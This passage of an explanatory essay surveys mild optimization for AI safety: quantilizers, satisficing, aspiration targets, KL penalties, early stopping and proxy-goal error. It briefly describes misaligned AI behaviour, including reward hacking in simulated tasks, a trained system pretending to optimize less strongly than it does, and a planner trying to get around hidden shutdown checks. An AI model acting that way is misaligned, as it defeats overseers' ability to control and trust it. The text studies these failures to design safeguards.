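| Top 10% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | None | 0.80 |

The system gets the best guarantee by picking from the top 10% when its average error is 0.01, and it can safely pick from the top 1% when the error is 0.001. In Gillen's own, more general version, the system keeps a probability distribution over possible true objectives and chooses plans that do best in the worst case still consistent with the measured accuracy. It sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain.

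Limiting optimization widens the range of goals that are safe to give a system. A painting robot would need accurate scores for ordinary ways of painting a car, but it would only need to be uncertain about how bad it is to dismantle the neighbourhood. Gillen argues that uncertainty is much easier to learn than human values, because a simple rule may be enough: be less certain the further a situation is from the training examples.

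Gillen offers a more definite place to stop optimizing than Maier and colleagues do. The method keeps the system close enough to familiar plans for a measurement made on those plans to remain informative, though it does not find the breaking point. It offers little assurance about situations that never occur in the base distribution, and people can rate only outcomes that they understand. Loose measurements also limit optimization more than necessary. Gillen cites a mathematically derived bound of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its estimated true error was 1.8%. A ninefold overestimate like this would force a quantilizer to pick from a fraction nine times as large to keep the same guarantee. Gillen also warns that a trained system might pretend to optimize less strongly than it does, and that developers would be tempted to bypass a limit that made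 their system less capable.

Gillen has since noted that most of his writing from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), he proposed a different use for withheld information. Designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways and give the system only some of the descriptions. If the goal is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes, the hidden checks might be that the plan uses the kettle in the kitchen, makes no loud noise and leaves the building's energy use about the same. A plan that meets the goal but fails a check has probably exploited an error, so the system shuts down. A planner that knew about the checks could try to get around them. Gillen tries to remove its motive for doing so, but his method depends on specifying the system's beliefs very carefully. One commenter objected that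 such checks would also block clever, unexpected solutions. Gillen replied that this happens only if designers check for things they expect but do not want.

### Why a bounded task asks less of a goal

A bounded task is one that a system can complete with limited space, time and effort. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses an example from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's score is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it keeps pouring because, like the robot with the pink car, it can never be certain that it has finished. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it can fill the cauldron and stop. A system that works this way is called a satisficer.

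This rule lets the broomstick stop but does not make it act moderately. Flooding the workshop also gives a better than 95% chance of a full cauldron, and the rule does not cover what the broomstick does after 1 p.m. Some part of the system might have an open-ended aim of its own, such as using memory as efficiently as possible. Arbital therefore suggests combining bounded tasks with mild optimization and a penalty on side effects.

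An open-ended goal has to rank every future the system could bring about, including ones nobody has imagined, because the system will keep moving towards whichever ranks highest. For a bounded task, designers only have to describe what counts as doing that task safely. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of curing cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects. That is hard to describe, but probably easier to describe than everything people value. The system can also ask its users about unclear cases, and it needs only enough power for the task. The users decide which tasks are good for the world in the long run, so the system does not have to make that difficult judgement, but the users will be continually tempted to misuse the system.

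Christiano disputed much of this in the comments on the entry. He argued that a system could predict people's instructions instead of waiting for them, and that having to consult people on every longer-term decision would put a system at an enormous disadvantage. In his view, most prediction errors would be harmless, because even a rough model of people would predict that they do not give orders that lead to their own deaths. He also doubted that a system could avoid harm without predicting what people would count as harm.

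Yudkowsky replied that a strong search might find a proposal that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. He thought it was probably much easier to get a cautious, low-impact system to make a burrito than to get one to predict what people would think of the effects of AI burrito-making on society. Much of their disagreement is about whether designers can define a side effect without already knowing what people value.

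### Substitute, first stage or backup

Researchers who favour limiting optimization disagree about how much a limit can achieve. The most ambitious view is that a limit can substitute for the right goal. *Culture in the Code* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that values make poor optimization targets even when designers specify them well. Many values have a right amount that depends on the situation and the people involved, so a system that maximizes them will overshoot. Maximizing a fixed target also leaves people less room to revise what they value. Maier and colleagues come close too, since they think it is practically impossible to specify human preferences exactly.

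Neither paper shows that limiting optimization would be enough to make AI safe. A mild optimizer still needs a goal, and a robot whose goal is to wreck cars is unsafe even if it makes only a moderate effort. For limits to replace alignment entirely, the fourth premise would also have to hold for nearly everything people want from AI.

Gillen's 2023 proposal treats the limit as a first stage. He wanted a system that could safely run an experiment or solve a mathematical problem, so that researchers could use it to help solve alignment properly. Arbital's entry similarly suggests that bounded tasks might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one while leaving the system powerful enough to do something decisive. On this view, moderate optimization only has to be enough for the work that leads to a better solution. But if alignment research turns out to be the kind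 of large-scale, novel science that Gillen and his co-author discussed in 2024, a system that can do it may already be dangerous.

*Mild optimization* treats the limit as a backup and gives the example of an impact penalty with a subtle flaw. A system that tries to get its measured impact as close to zero as possible is likely to find the flaw. A mild optimizer is less likely to, because it does not try as hard to minimize the penalty. Cross and colleagues also want limits such as quantilizers in addition to training before deployment. The case for a backup is the best supported of the three because it assumes the least. It does not assume that specification is hopeless or that most tasks are easy, only that the harm prevented outweighs the lost performance. Supporters of goal alignment can accept a backup and keep their own approach.

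### Ranked safety objectives with a bounded task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines the approaches by specifying a few safety objectives and ranking them above a bounded reward for the task. In order of priority, the system should:

1. wait for human approval before it acts;
2. keep its off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid actions that permanently remove future options;
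5. do the task well.

The system maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety violation. Suppose the task's value lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the system acts without approval, its weighted score for deference falls from 10 to −10, a loss of 20. It could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task, a total of 19, so it always does better by waiting.

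Nayebi proves that if all the scores are exact, the best policy in a single round satisfies all four safety objectives and only then pursues the task. This makes the system corrigible but not necessarily beneficial, because people could approve a harmful plan. To guarantee that the system does no harm on average, Nayebi also assumes that the overseer switches it off whenever the evidence suggests that shutdown would be better, and that shutting it down at the start has an expected value of at least zero.

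If the system has to learn its scores, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most a constant times (*c* + 4*m*). Here *c* is how far the system's planning falls short of the best possible total score, and *m* is the largest error in the learned score. Keeping *m* small is demanding, because the score has to be nearly right in every situation, not just on average. Supporters of the first three premises doubt that designers can achieve this. A system that searches hard for a high truthfulness score may find a lie that wrongly receives one. Nayebi accepts that reward hacking remains a risk, but argues that the design turns it into the more familiar problem of collecting good data and measuring the right things.

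Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It depends on a discount factor *γ*, the weight the system gives to the next round relative to the current one. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed a threshold. One of the margins is always smaller than *w*, the weight on avoiding irreversible actions, while the threshold is always larger than 8*w*γ/(1 − γ). That margin can exceed the threshold only if *γ* is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted systems. Even with *γ* at 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor of more than a billion, so the bound is informative only if the learned scores are almost perfect.

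The theorem also assumes that any new agents the system creates inherit the same five objectives. If an attacker rewrites those objectives, no general procedure can determine whether the altered system will ever violate its safety conditions, although Nayebi shows that it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

Nayebi's design restricts what the system may do for the sake of its task, but not how hard it searches. Adding mild optimization would weaken the proof, because a system that settled for a good enough total score would have a larger planning shortfall *c*, and the bound on safety failures rises with *c*.

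## How a limit on optimization works

The oldest way to limit optimization is satisficing, the rule that let the broomstick stop once it had a good enough plan. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 described agents that search for an option that meets an aspiration level instead of optimizing.

The broomstick could still flood the workshop, because a flood also met its threshold. Taylor and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the order of the search. If a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible. That plan passes, so the system stops searching. A satisficer is safe if it comes across easy plans before extreme ones, and nothing in the rule makes that happen. (It may also decide that building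 a maximizer is an acceptable plan.)

Researchers have tried to fix the rule in two ways. One replaces the minimum with a target that the system can overshoot. The other has the system choose at random among good plans that people might plausibly have carried out.

### Aiming at a target

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators design systems that try to make a measured quantity equal a target on average. The forum post *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* contrasts this with satisficing. A satisficer that must buy at least 20 apples can still buy every apple in town, but a system that must buy 20 on average misses its goal if it expects to buy 2,000.

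The target can also be a probability. Designers give every acceptable final state a score of 1 and every other state a score of 0, then set a target for the average score, such as 0.95. The pink-car robot kept using energy because a 0.9999 chance of success scored higher than a 0.999 chance. With a target of 0.95, both chances are too high, so the robot gains nothing by making it more certain that the car is painted.

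The post explains the basic algorithm with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market and always arrive before it closes, or take public transport and have a two-thirds chance of arriving in time. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The robot first works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest number of apples it could expect after each action.

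| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The robot could hit it on average by getting six apples with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise staying at home. But a system that always mixes the two extremes is dangerous. If its task were to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore lets the robot use intermediate actions:

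1. Give each action its own target, which is the current target if the action's range includes it and otherwise the nearest end of the range. Here the targets are 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
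4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the result.
5. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new range, and repeat until the task ends.

If the robot picks the pair of staying at home and walking in step 2, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack, for an average of 2.5 apples. If it picks the pair of staying at home and public transport, it always takes public transport, because that action's target is already 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it arrives two-thirds of the time, the average is again 2.5.

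The post proves that this always works if the robot's model of the world is correct and the target is within reach at the start. The proof doesn't depend on which two actions the robot picks in step 2, so designers can use that choice to favour safer actions.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as any mix of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. The set of combinations that the system can achieve may have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works inside a simpler one, such as a triangle for two quantities, whose corners are the average results of a few reference policies. The preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The method applies to finite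 problems in which no state recurs, and it needs a model of the environment.

The guarantee covers only the quantities that designers measure, and only their averages. Ten stolen oranges meet the fruit target because they cost less than one euro each. The system has no reason to acquire an extreme number of oranges, but only the extra safety criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic, could steer it away from theft. An aspiration therefore works well for keeping quantities from becoming extreme but does little by itself to prevent harms that nobody thought to measure.

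### Choosing at random among good plans

Quantilizers address unmeasured harm. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 agenda, proposed them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* summarizes. A quantilizer needs a proxy score U(a) for each action *a*, a base distribution D(a) and a fraction *q*. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to *q*. It then chooses among those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Its probability of taking an action is

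Q(a) = D(a) / q if *a* is in the top fraction *q*, and 0 if it is not.

If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in the base distribution.

It follows that no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

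Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times that expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Designers can use this bound without knowing what the hidden cost is, as long as they believe it is low on average when actions are drawn from the base distribution.

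Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. Their visible values rise in equal steps from 0.1 to 100, but the plan with the highest visible value also has a hidden loss of 1,000.

| How the system chooses | Average visible value | Expected hidden loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan (*q* = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Top half (*q* = 0.5) | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| Top 10% (*q* = 0.1) | 95 | 10 | 85 |
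| Top 1% (*q* = 0.01) | 99.6 | 100 | −0.4 |
| Best plan only (maximizer) | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

This is the worst case that the bound allows, because the harmful plan has the highest score. If it were in the bottom half, every quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 or below would avoid it. The best choice here is to pick from about the top 14%, but designers who can see only the second column can't work that out. Demski and Garrabrant describe *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. In the table, going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds less than 5 to the visible value and 90 to the expected loss.

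The system chooses at random among the top-ranked actions because its designers don't know which actions carry the hidden cost. Suppose they require that the expected hidden cost never exceed 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost turns out to be. If the system made any one action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a cost attached to that action alone would break the limit. Every action's probability is therefore capped at 1/*q* times its base probability. The best strategy for the proxy score under this requirement is to raise the highest-scoring actions to the cap and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

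Gillen's method sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans, which a standard quantilizer keeps. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that cutting off the top can be right if the proxy's errors grow quickly enough there. The standard quantilizer's guarantee assumes only that the proxy is close to the true objective on average across the base distribution. Under that assumption, cutting off the top lowers the guaranteed value.

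*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a version that is closer to satisficing. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then goes to one chosen at random from those where the observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose a household robot finds 100 places with a high reward, but the reward in the shower is the result of a fault. If the shower shows the highest reward, a maximizer will stay there, while the randomizing robot has a 1% chance of doing so. This works only while genuine high rewards outnumber corrupt ones. Raising the threshold can leave corrupt rewards in the majority, just as lowering *q* raises the risk in the table.

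The bound is also limited to a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a system sets ten valves one after another, each time choosing from the better half of the possible settings. Any particular combination can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. If each setting causes harm separately, the total expected harm at most doubles. But if a leak requires one specific combination, its probability can rise by a factor of 1,024. The system could avoid this by choosing once from the better half of complete ten-valve plans, but it would then need a base distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain for a long task.

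### When quantilizers give the best guarantee

The cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is bad. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers the case where it may also be good. Carey models an action's true value as the sum of an explicit part U, which the system is given, and an implicit part I, which it isn't. Human demonstrations of the task serve as the base distribution. Carey assumes that their average implicit value is at least −*k*, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should still show it in the demonstrations.

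The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed value across all the implicit parts that meet this condition. Which strategy that is depends on what else the designers know about I.

| Limit on the implicit part | Best strategy | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average U − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*c* | Optimize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − *c*, or average U of the demonstrations − *k* |
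| No limit | Imitate | Average U of the demonstrations − *k* |

In the example of the 1,000 plans, picking a plan at random had an expected hidden loss of 1, so *k* is 1. If the implicit part is never positive, *c* is 0 in the first row, and picking from the top 10% guarantees 95 − 10 = 85, as before. If a plan can also have a hidden benefit of up to 1, the guarantee falls by another 9, to 76. It falls because hidden benefits in some demonstrations may offset larger harms in others, which makes a good average weaker evidence of how bad the worst plans are.

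Suppose instead that hidden benefits can be of any size, but no hidden loss is greater than 20. A maximizer then guarantees at least 100 − 20 = 80, while imitation guarantees 49. Picking from the top 10% guarantees only 75, because all of these plans might lose 20 while the compensating benefits are in plans the quantilizer never picks. If the largest possible loss were 1,000, imitation would give the highest guarantee. A quantilizer's guarantee can fall between the other two, but it never exceeds both.

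If the hidden costs and benefits of actions can be arbitrarily large, any departure from the human demonstrations can be disastrous. A system that departs from them must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The first action could have an enormous hidden cost that is offset in the demonstrations by an enormous hidden benefit of the second, and only exact imitation preserves that balance.

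Carey also considers methods that score each action by a weighted sum of its proxy value and its resemblance to the demonstrations, then take the action with the highest score. In the first case, where quantilizers do best, these methods can lose an unlimited amount. When the range of actions is continuous, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the demonstrations provide no information about the loss from always choosing that action.

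The condition that favours quantilizers seems reasonable for many bounded tasks. For example, many ways of painting a car do hidden damage, and few bring a huge benefit that nobody mentioned. The condition is less reasonable for actions with long-run effects. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, and in this case only imitation is safe.

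Carey then tested the idea on three simulated tasks. In each, the system received a proxy reward that differed from the true score:

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to get from a valley to a finishing line as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. A system trained on the proxy drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
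- **Hopper.** A simulated robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle, and the system trained on the proxy leaned forward until it fell. There were 3,835 human demonstrations.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy was the normal score in an Atari game. The true score subtracted a penalty for time that the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce for ever and earn points. The system trained on the proxy trapped the ball. There were 380 recorded human games.

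The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy only the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy, with *q* ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with the system trained on the proxy.

The quantilizers got higher true scores than the proxy-trained system in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also scored substantially higher than the imitator, but those with larger values of *q* did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the proxy-trained baseline.

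Video Pinball should have been the quantilizers' best task, because it was the only one where the implicit part could never be positive. Carey points out that, unlike in the theory, the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations rather than the full base distribution, and the networks copied even those imperfectly. The top 1% of 380 games is only about four games, so a shortage of data may explain some of the result. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give much weaker support for quantilizing over copying people, which is the comparison that matters to anyone who already has good demonstrations.

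### The KL penalty

The KL penalty that developers add when they train language models is a softer limit. It is based on the divergence between a system's behaviour P and the behaviour D of a reference system:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / D(a))

The unit of divergence is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain the divergence as how much evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the actions came from the new system and not from the reference. Developers often adjust the strength of the penalty, *β*, during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

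A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while the KL penalty adds up the changes across all actions, weighting each by how often the new system takes that action. A huge increase in the probability of one rare action can therefore add very little to the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a formula for the amount. Suppose the reference system takes an action with a probability of 10^−30, and the new system takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference system. The action adds 0.01 × ln(10^28), or about 0.64 nats, to the penalty. The slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts about 0.01, so the total is about 0.63 nats.

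A quantilizer makes every action it can take 1/*q* times as likely, so its divergence is ln(1/*q*). For the same divergence, *q* would be about 0.53, so no action would become more than 1.9 times as likely. If the rare action is a catastrophe, the KL limit allows it to happen once in 100 tries, while the quantile limit allows it about twice in 10^30 tries.

Designers could set a tighter KL limit, but it would also restrict harmless changes. To keep the probability of the catastrophe below one in a million, they would need a limit of about 0.00005 nats. When the photo assistant went from asking before 30% of file deletions to asking before 63%, that change alone produced a divergence of about 0.24 nats.

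A system with a KL penalty won't necessarily use the rare action. Under the penalty, an action's probability grows only in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is its score, so an action needs a score about 64β above the typical one to go from 10^−30 to 1%. If all scores lie within a range of 1 and β is 0.1, no action can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. When scores are bounded, the KL penalty therefore also caps how much more likely an action can become, though the cap is loose.

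If scores are unbounded, the outcome depends on how rare extreme errors are. Kwa and colleagues study rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose one in *t*² of the original system's responses has a reward above *t*. Raising the probability of such responses to 10/*t* adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original system is then about 0.08 nats when *t* is 1,000, and only 0.00015 nats when *t* is a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence becomes as small as one likes, and if the extreme rewards come from errors, the responses may be no better than before. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, loosening the penalty on divergence keeps improving the true result.

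The same split appears with a random satisficer, a system that picks at random from everything above a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings true quality back to where it started.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and add only 0.026 to the average reward, too little to make this way of cheating worthwhile. Later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

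Other common measures of distance work less well than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues discuss total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability has moved. A limit on this distance lets the system move 1% of its probability to any action, even one that the reference system never takes, whereas the KL penalty for such a move is infinite.

This protection disappears if the reference system only imitates the people designers trust. Suppose a person never deletes the backups, but a model of that person deletes them 0.1% of the time. A new system that also deletes them 0.1% of the time has not departed from the model, even though its departure from the person is infinite. A quantilizer built on the same model starts with the same error and can multiply it by 1/*q*.

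### Early stopping

Programmers have long weakened systems on purpose. Taylor and colleagues note that developers of computer games limit how far ahead a program searches, because "challenge the human player, but not too much" is hard to write down as a goal. Early stopping, one of the limits Maier and colleagues suggested, similarly limits training. Taylor and colleagues call it an ad hoc form of mild optimization.

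Early stopping limits optimization because training starts from the reference system and moves away from it gradually. In an idealized case, it gives the same result as a KL penalty. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηr), where *η* is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After *n* steps, each response's original probability has been multiplied by e^(nηr) and rescaled, which is the same result as a KL penalty with *β* equal to 1/(*nη*).

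With a step size of 0.1, the photo assistant would go from asking 30% of the time to 63% after 10 steps, 88% after 20 and 99% after 40. Stopping at step 10 has the same effect as training to the end with *β* at 1. Real training is messier, because all of a network's responses depend on the same weights, so a step that changes one response changes others. Early stopping also has the same weakness as the KL penalty, because it limits the overall change but sets no cap on any single action.

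Developers also have to know when to stop. If they only want to avoid fitting the training data too closely, they can test the system on fresh examples with known answers and stop when its results get worse. If the proxy itself is flawed, its scores on fresh examples will have the same flaw and may keep rising, so developers need independent evidence of the true objective, such as new human ratings.

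### Measuring optimization in bits

Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that it was unclear how to measure optimization, and therefore how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard. Yudkowsky had proposed one measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate it, one finds the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, then counts how many times the full set must be halved to reach that share. This number, log2(1/share), is the amount of optimization in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a system achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the system has used 2 bits of optimization.

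The natural measure of a quantilizer's optimization is log2(1/*q*) bits. Every action it takes is in the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, so each one represents at least that many bits.

| Fraction *q* | Bits of optimization, log2(1/*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 |

This is also the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution, converted from nats to bits. Cohen and colleagues mention that researchers studying reward model overoptimization also used KL divergence to measure how much optimization had taken place.

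A count of bits depends on what people would expect without optimization. Choosing a sensible route to work takes many bits compared with turning at random at every corner, but almost none compared with taking another commuter's route. The count is also a poor guide to the worst case. The system that raised the probability of an action from one in 10^30 to 1% departed from its reference by only 0.9 bits, less than a quantilizer that picks from the top half does.

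One objection to quantilizers, based on this measure, is that they are nothing new. A perfect optimizer limited to 20 bits of output can specify any one of about a million strategies. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, as it would if it consisted of random computer programs, the best 20-bit strategy has a base probability of very roughly one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* set about that low will therefore do at least as well. Conversely, the optimizer can choose from a fixed list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. The first few million entries will almost certainly include one from the top millionth, and giving its position takes only slightly more than 20 bits. Each system can therefore roughly match the other's proxy score. Researchers have long doubted that restricting a powerful optimizer's output would make it safe, since a short message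 can do great harm. According to this objection, they should doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

The argument shows that the two systems are about equally good at scoring well on the proxy, but not that they are equally dangerous. Short harmful programs are already fairly common among random computer programs, so nobody should trust that base distribution. The same programs could be extremely rare among plans that a person might carry out, and a quantilizer would keep them rare. Even picking the best of a million random human plans can't make any plan more than a million times as likely as it was. The objection does establish that a small number of bits of optimization is not safe in itself, so the safety has to come from the base distribution.

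Cohen and colleagues prove a result that makes this harder to achieve. They consider an ideal learner that observes people's actions and then predicts what they would do. When something happens that it has never observed before, it still assigns some probability to people responding in a simple but extreme way, and maximizing a simple reward is a simple way to behave. Some policy therefore always gets close to the highest possible reward while departing from the learner's predictions by a limited number of bits. That limit depends on the length of the description needed to specify the reward, the new event and the target level of reward, and not on how safely the people behaved.

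Suppose these descriptions come to 300 bits. A language model that departs from its reference by an average of 0.01 bits per token uses 300 bits in 30,000 tokens, so a limit that looks strict for each token could allow the extreme policy over a long task. The system could behave exactly like its reference until the new event and then use the whole allowance at once. A quantilizer that chose once from the top 1% of ways to do the whole task would have only 6.6 bits to use.

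## How much error in the goal can be tolerated

Few people on either side expect an AI's goal to be perfect, so much of the disagreement is about what happens when the goal is imperfect. Turner expects values to survive many small flaws, while Cross and colleagues proved that one wrong rating can be enough to cause disaster. Both can be right, because the harm depends on the kind of error.

### Goals that leave something out

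*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that omit something people care about. It describes the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The system's proxy goal counts only some of the attributes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. The service starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

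| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true value rise together at first. After the middle row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

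The harm this does depends on how low the minimum is. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the model with a world of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The table shows what happens if the proxy counts only happiness.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
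|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

From the first row to the last, the system gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. A system optimizing a proxy that omits beauty will always make that trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world meets a condition called compactness, the loss can be made arbitrarily large by lowering the minimum value of an omitted attribute. Compactness roughly means that huge gains in one attribute can never make up for unlimited losses in another.

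The condition fails, for example, when *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Each unit of *x* that the system gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true value.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that the minimum is low. For example, if the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, and beauty cannot fall below zero, optimizing for happiness alone raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, even though proxies can clearly do harm under such measures.

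Neth proposes a condition called actual balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets the condition, because its value of 6 is more than the 4.25 that remains without beauty. A world that starts with 2 units of each does not. Whether an omission is harmful can therefore depend on whether the world already balances what people value.

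This account seems better because it compares the result with people's actual situation. But it covers only the end of the process, and neither version of the model predicts how soon the true value will start to fall.

### Goals that weigh things wrongly

The model also mainly covers one kind of proxy. Neth points out that a proxy can count everything people care about and still combine those things too simply, for example by adding two attributes that people weigh differently. A proxy can also measure something that people do not value but that usually accompanies what they do value.

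Cross and colleagues cite Neth's criticism and study proxies that include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some goals of this kind, the AI cooks as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

A system that optimizes a goal counting all the attributes always ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that every point on the frontier is the best point according to some goal of this kind. The worst outcome such a goal can produce is therefore the frontier point people like least.

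That leaves open how wrong the weights have to be. In the world of happiness and beauty, people weigh the two equally. If the proxy gives more weight to happiness, full optimization has these results:

| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

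Doubling the weight of happiness reduces the true value by less than 3%, even with unlimited optimization. These results would be the same if beauty could fall to −100. In that case, leaving beauty out altogether would lose about 102 units, but counting it at a tenth of its proper weight would prevent nearly all of that loss.

So much error in the goal can be tolerated because each additional unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. If the system could always trade one unit of beauty for one of happiness, it would give up all the beauty whenever its proxy gave happiness slightly more weight than beauty. That would be disastrous if people needed some of each. Supporters of goal alignment can therefore accept rough weights where trade-offs become steeper, but they need much more accurate weights where trade-offs stay constant.

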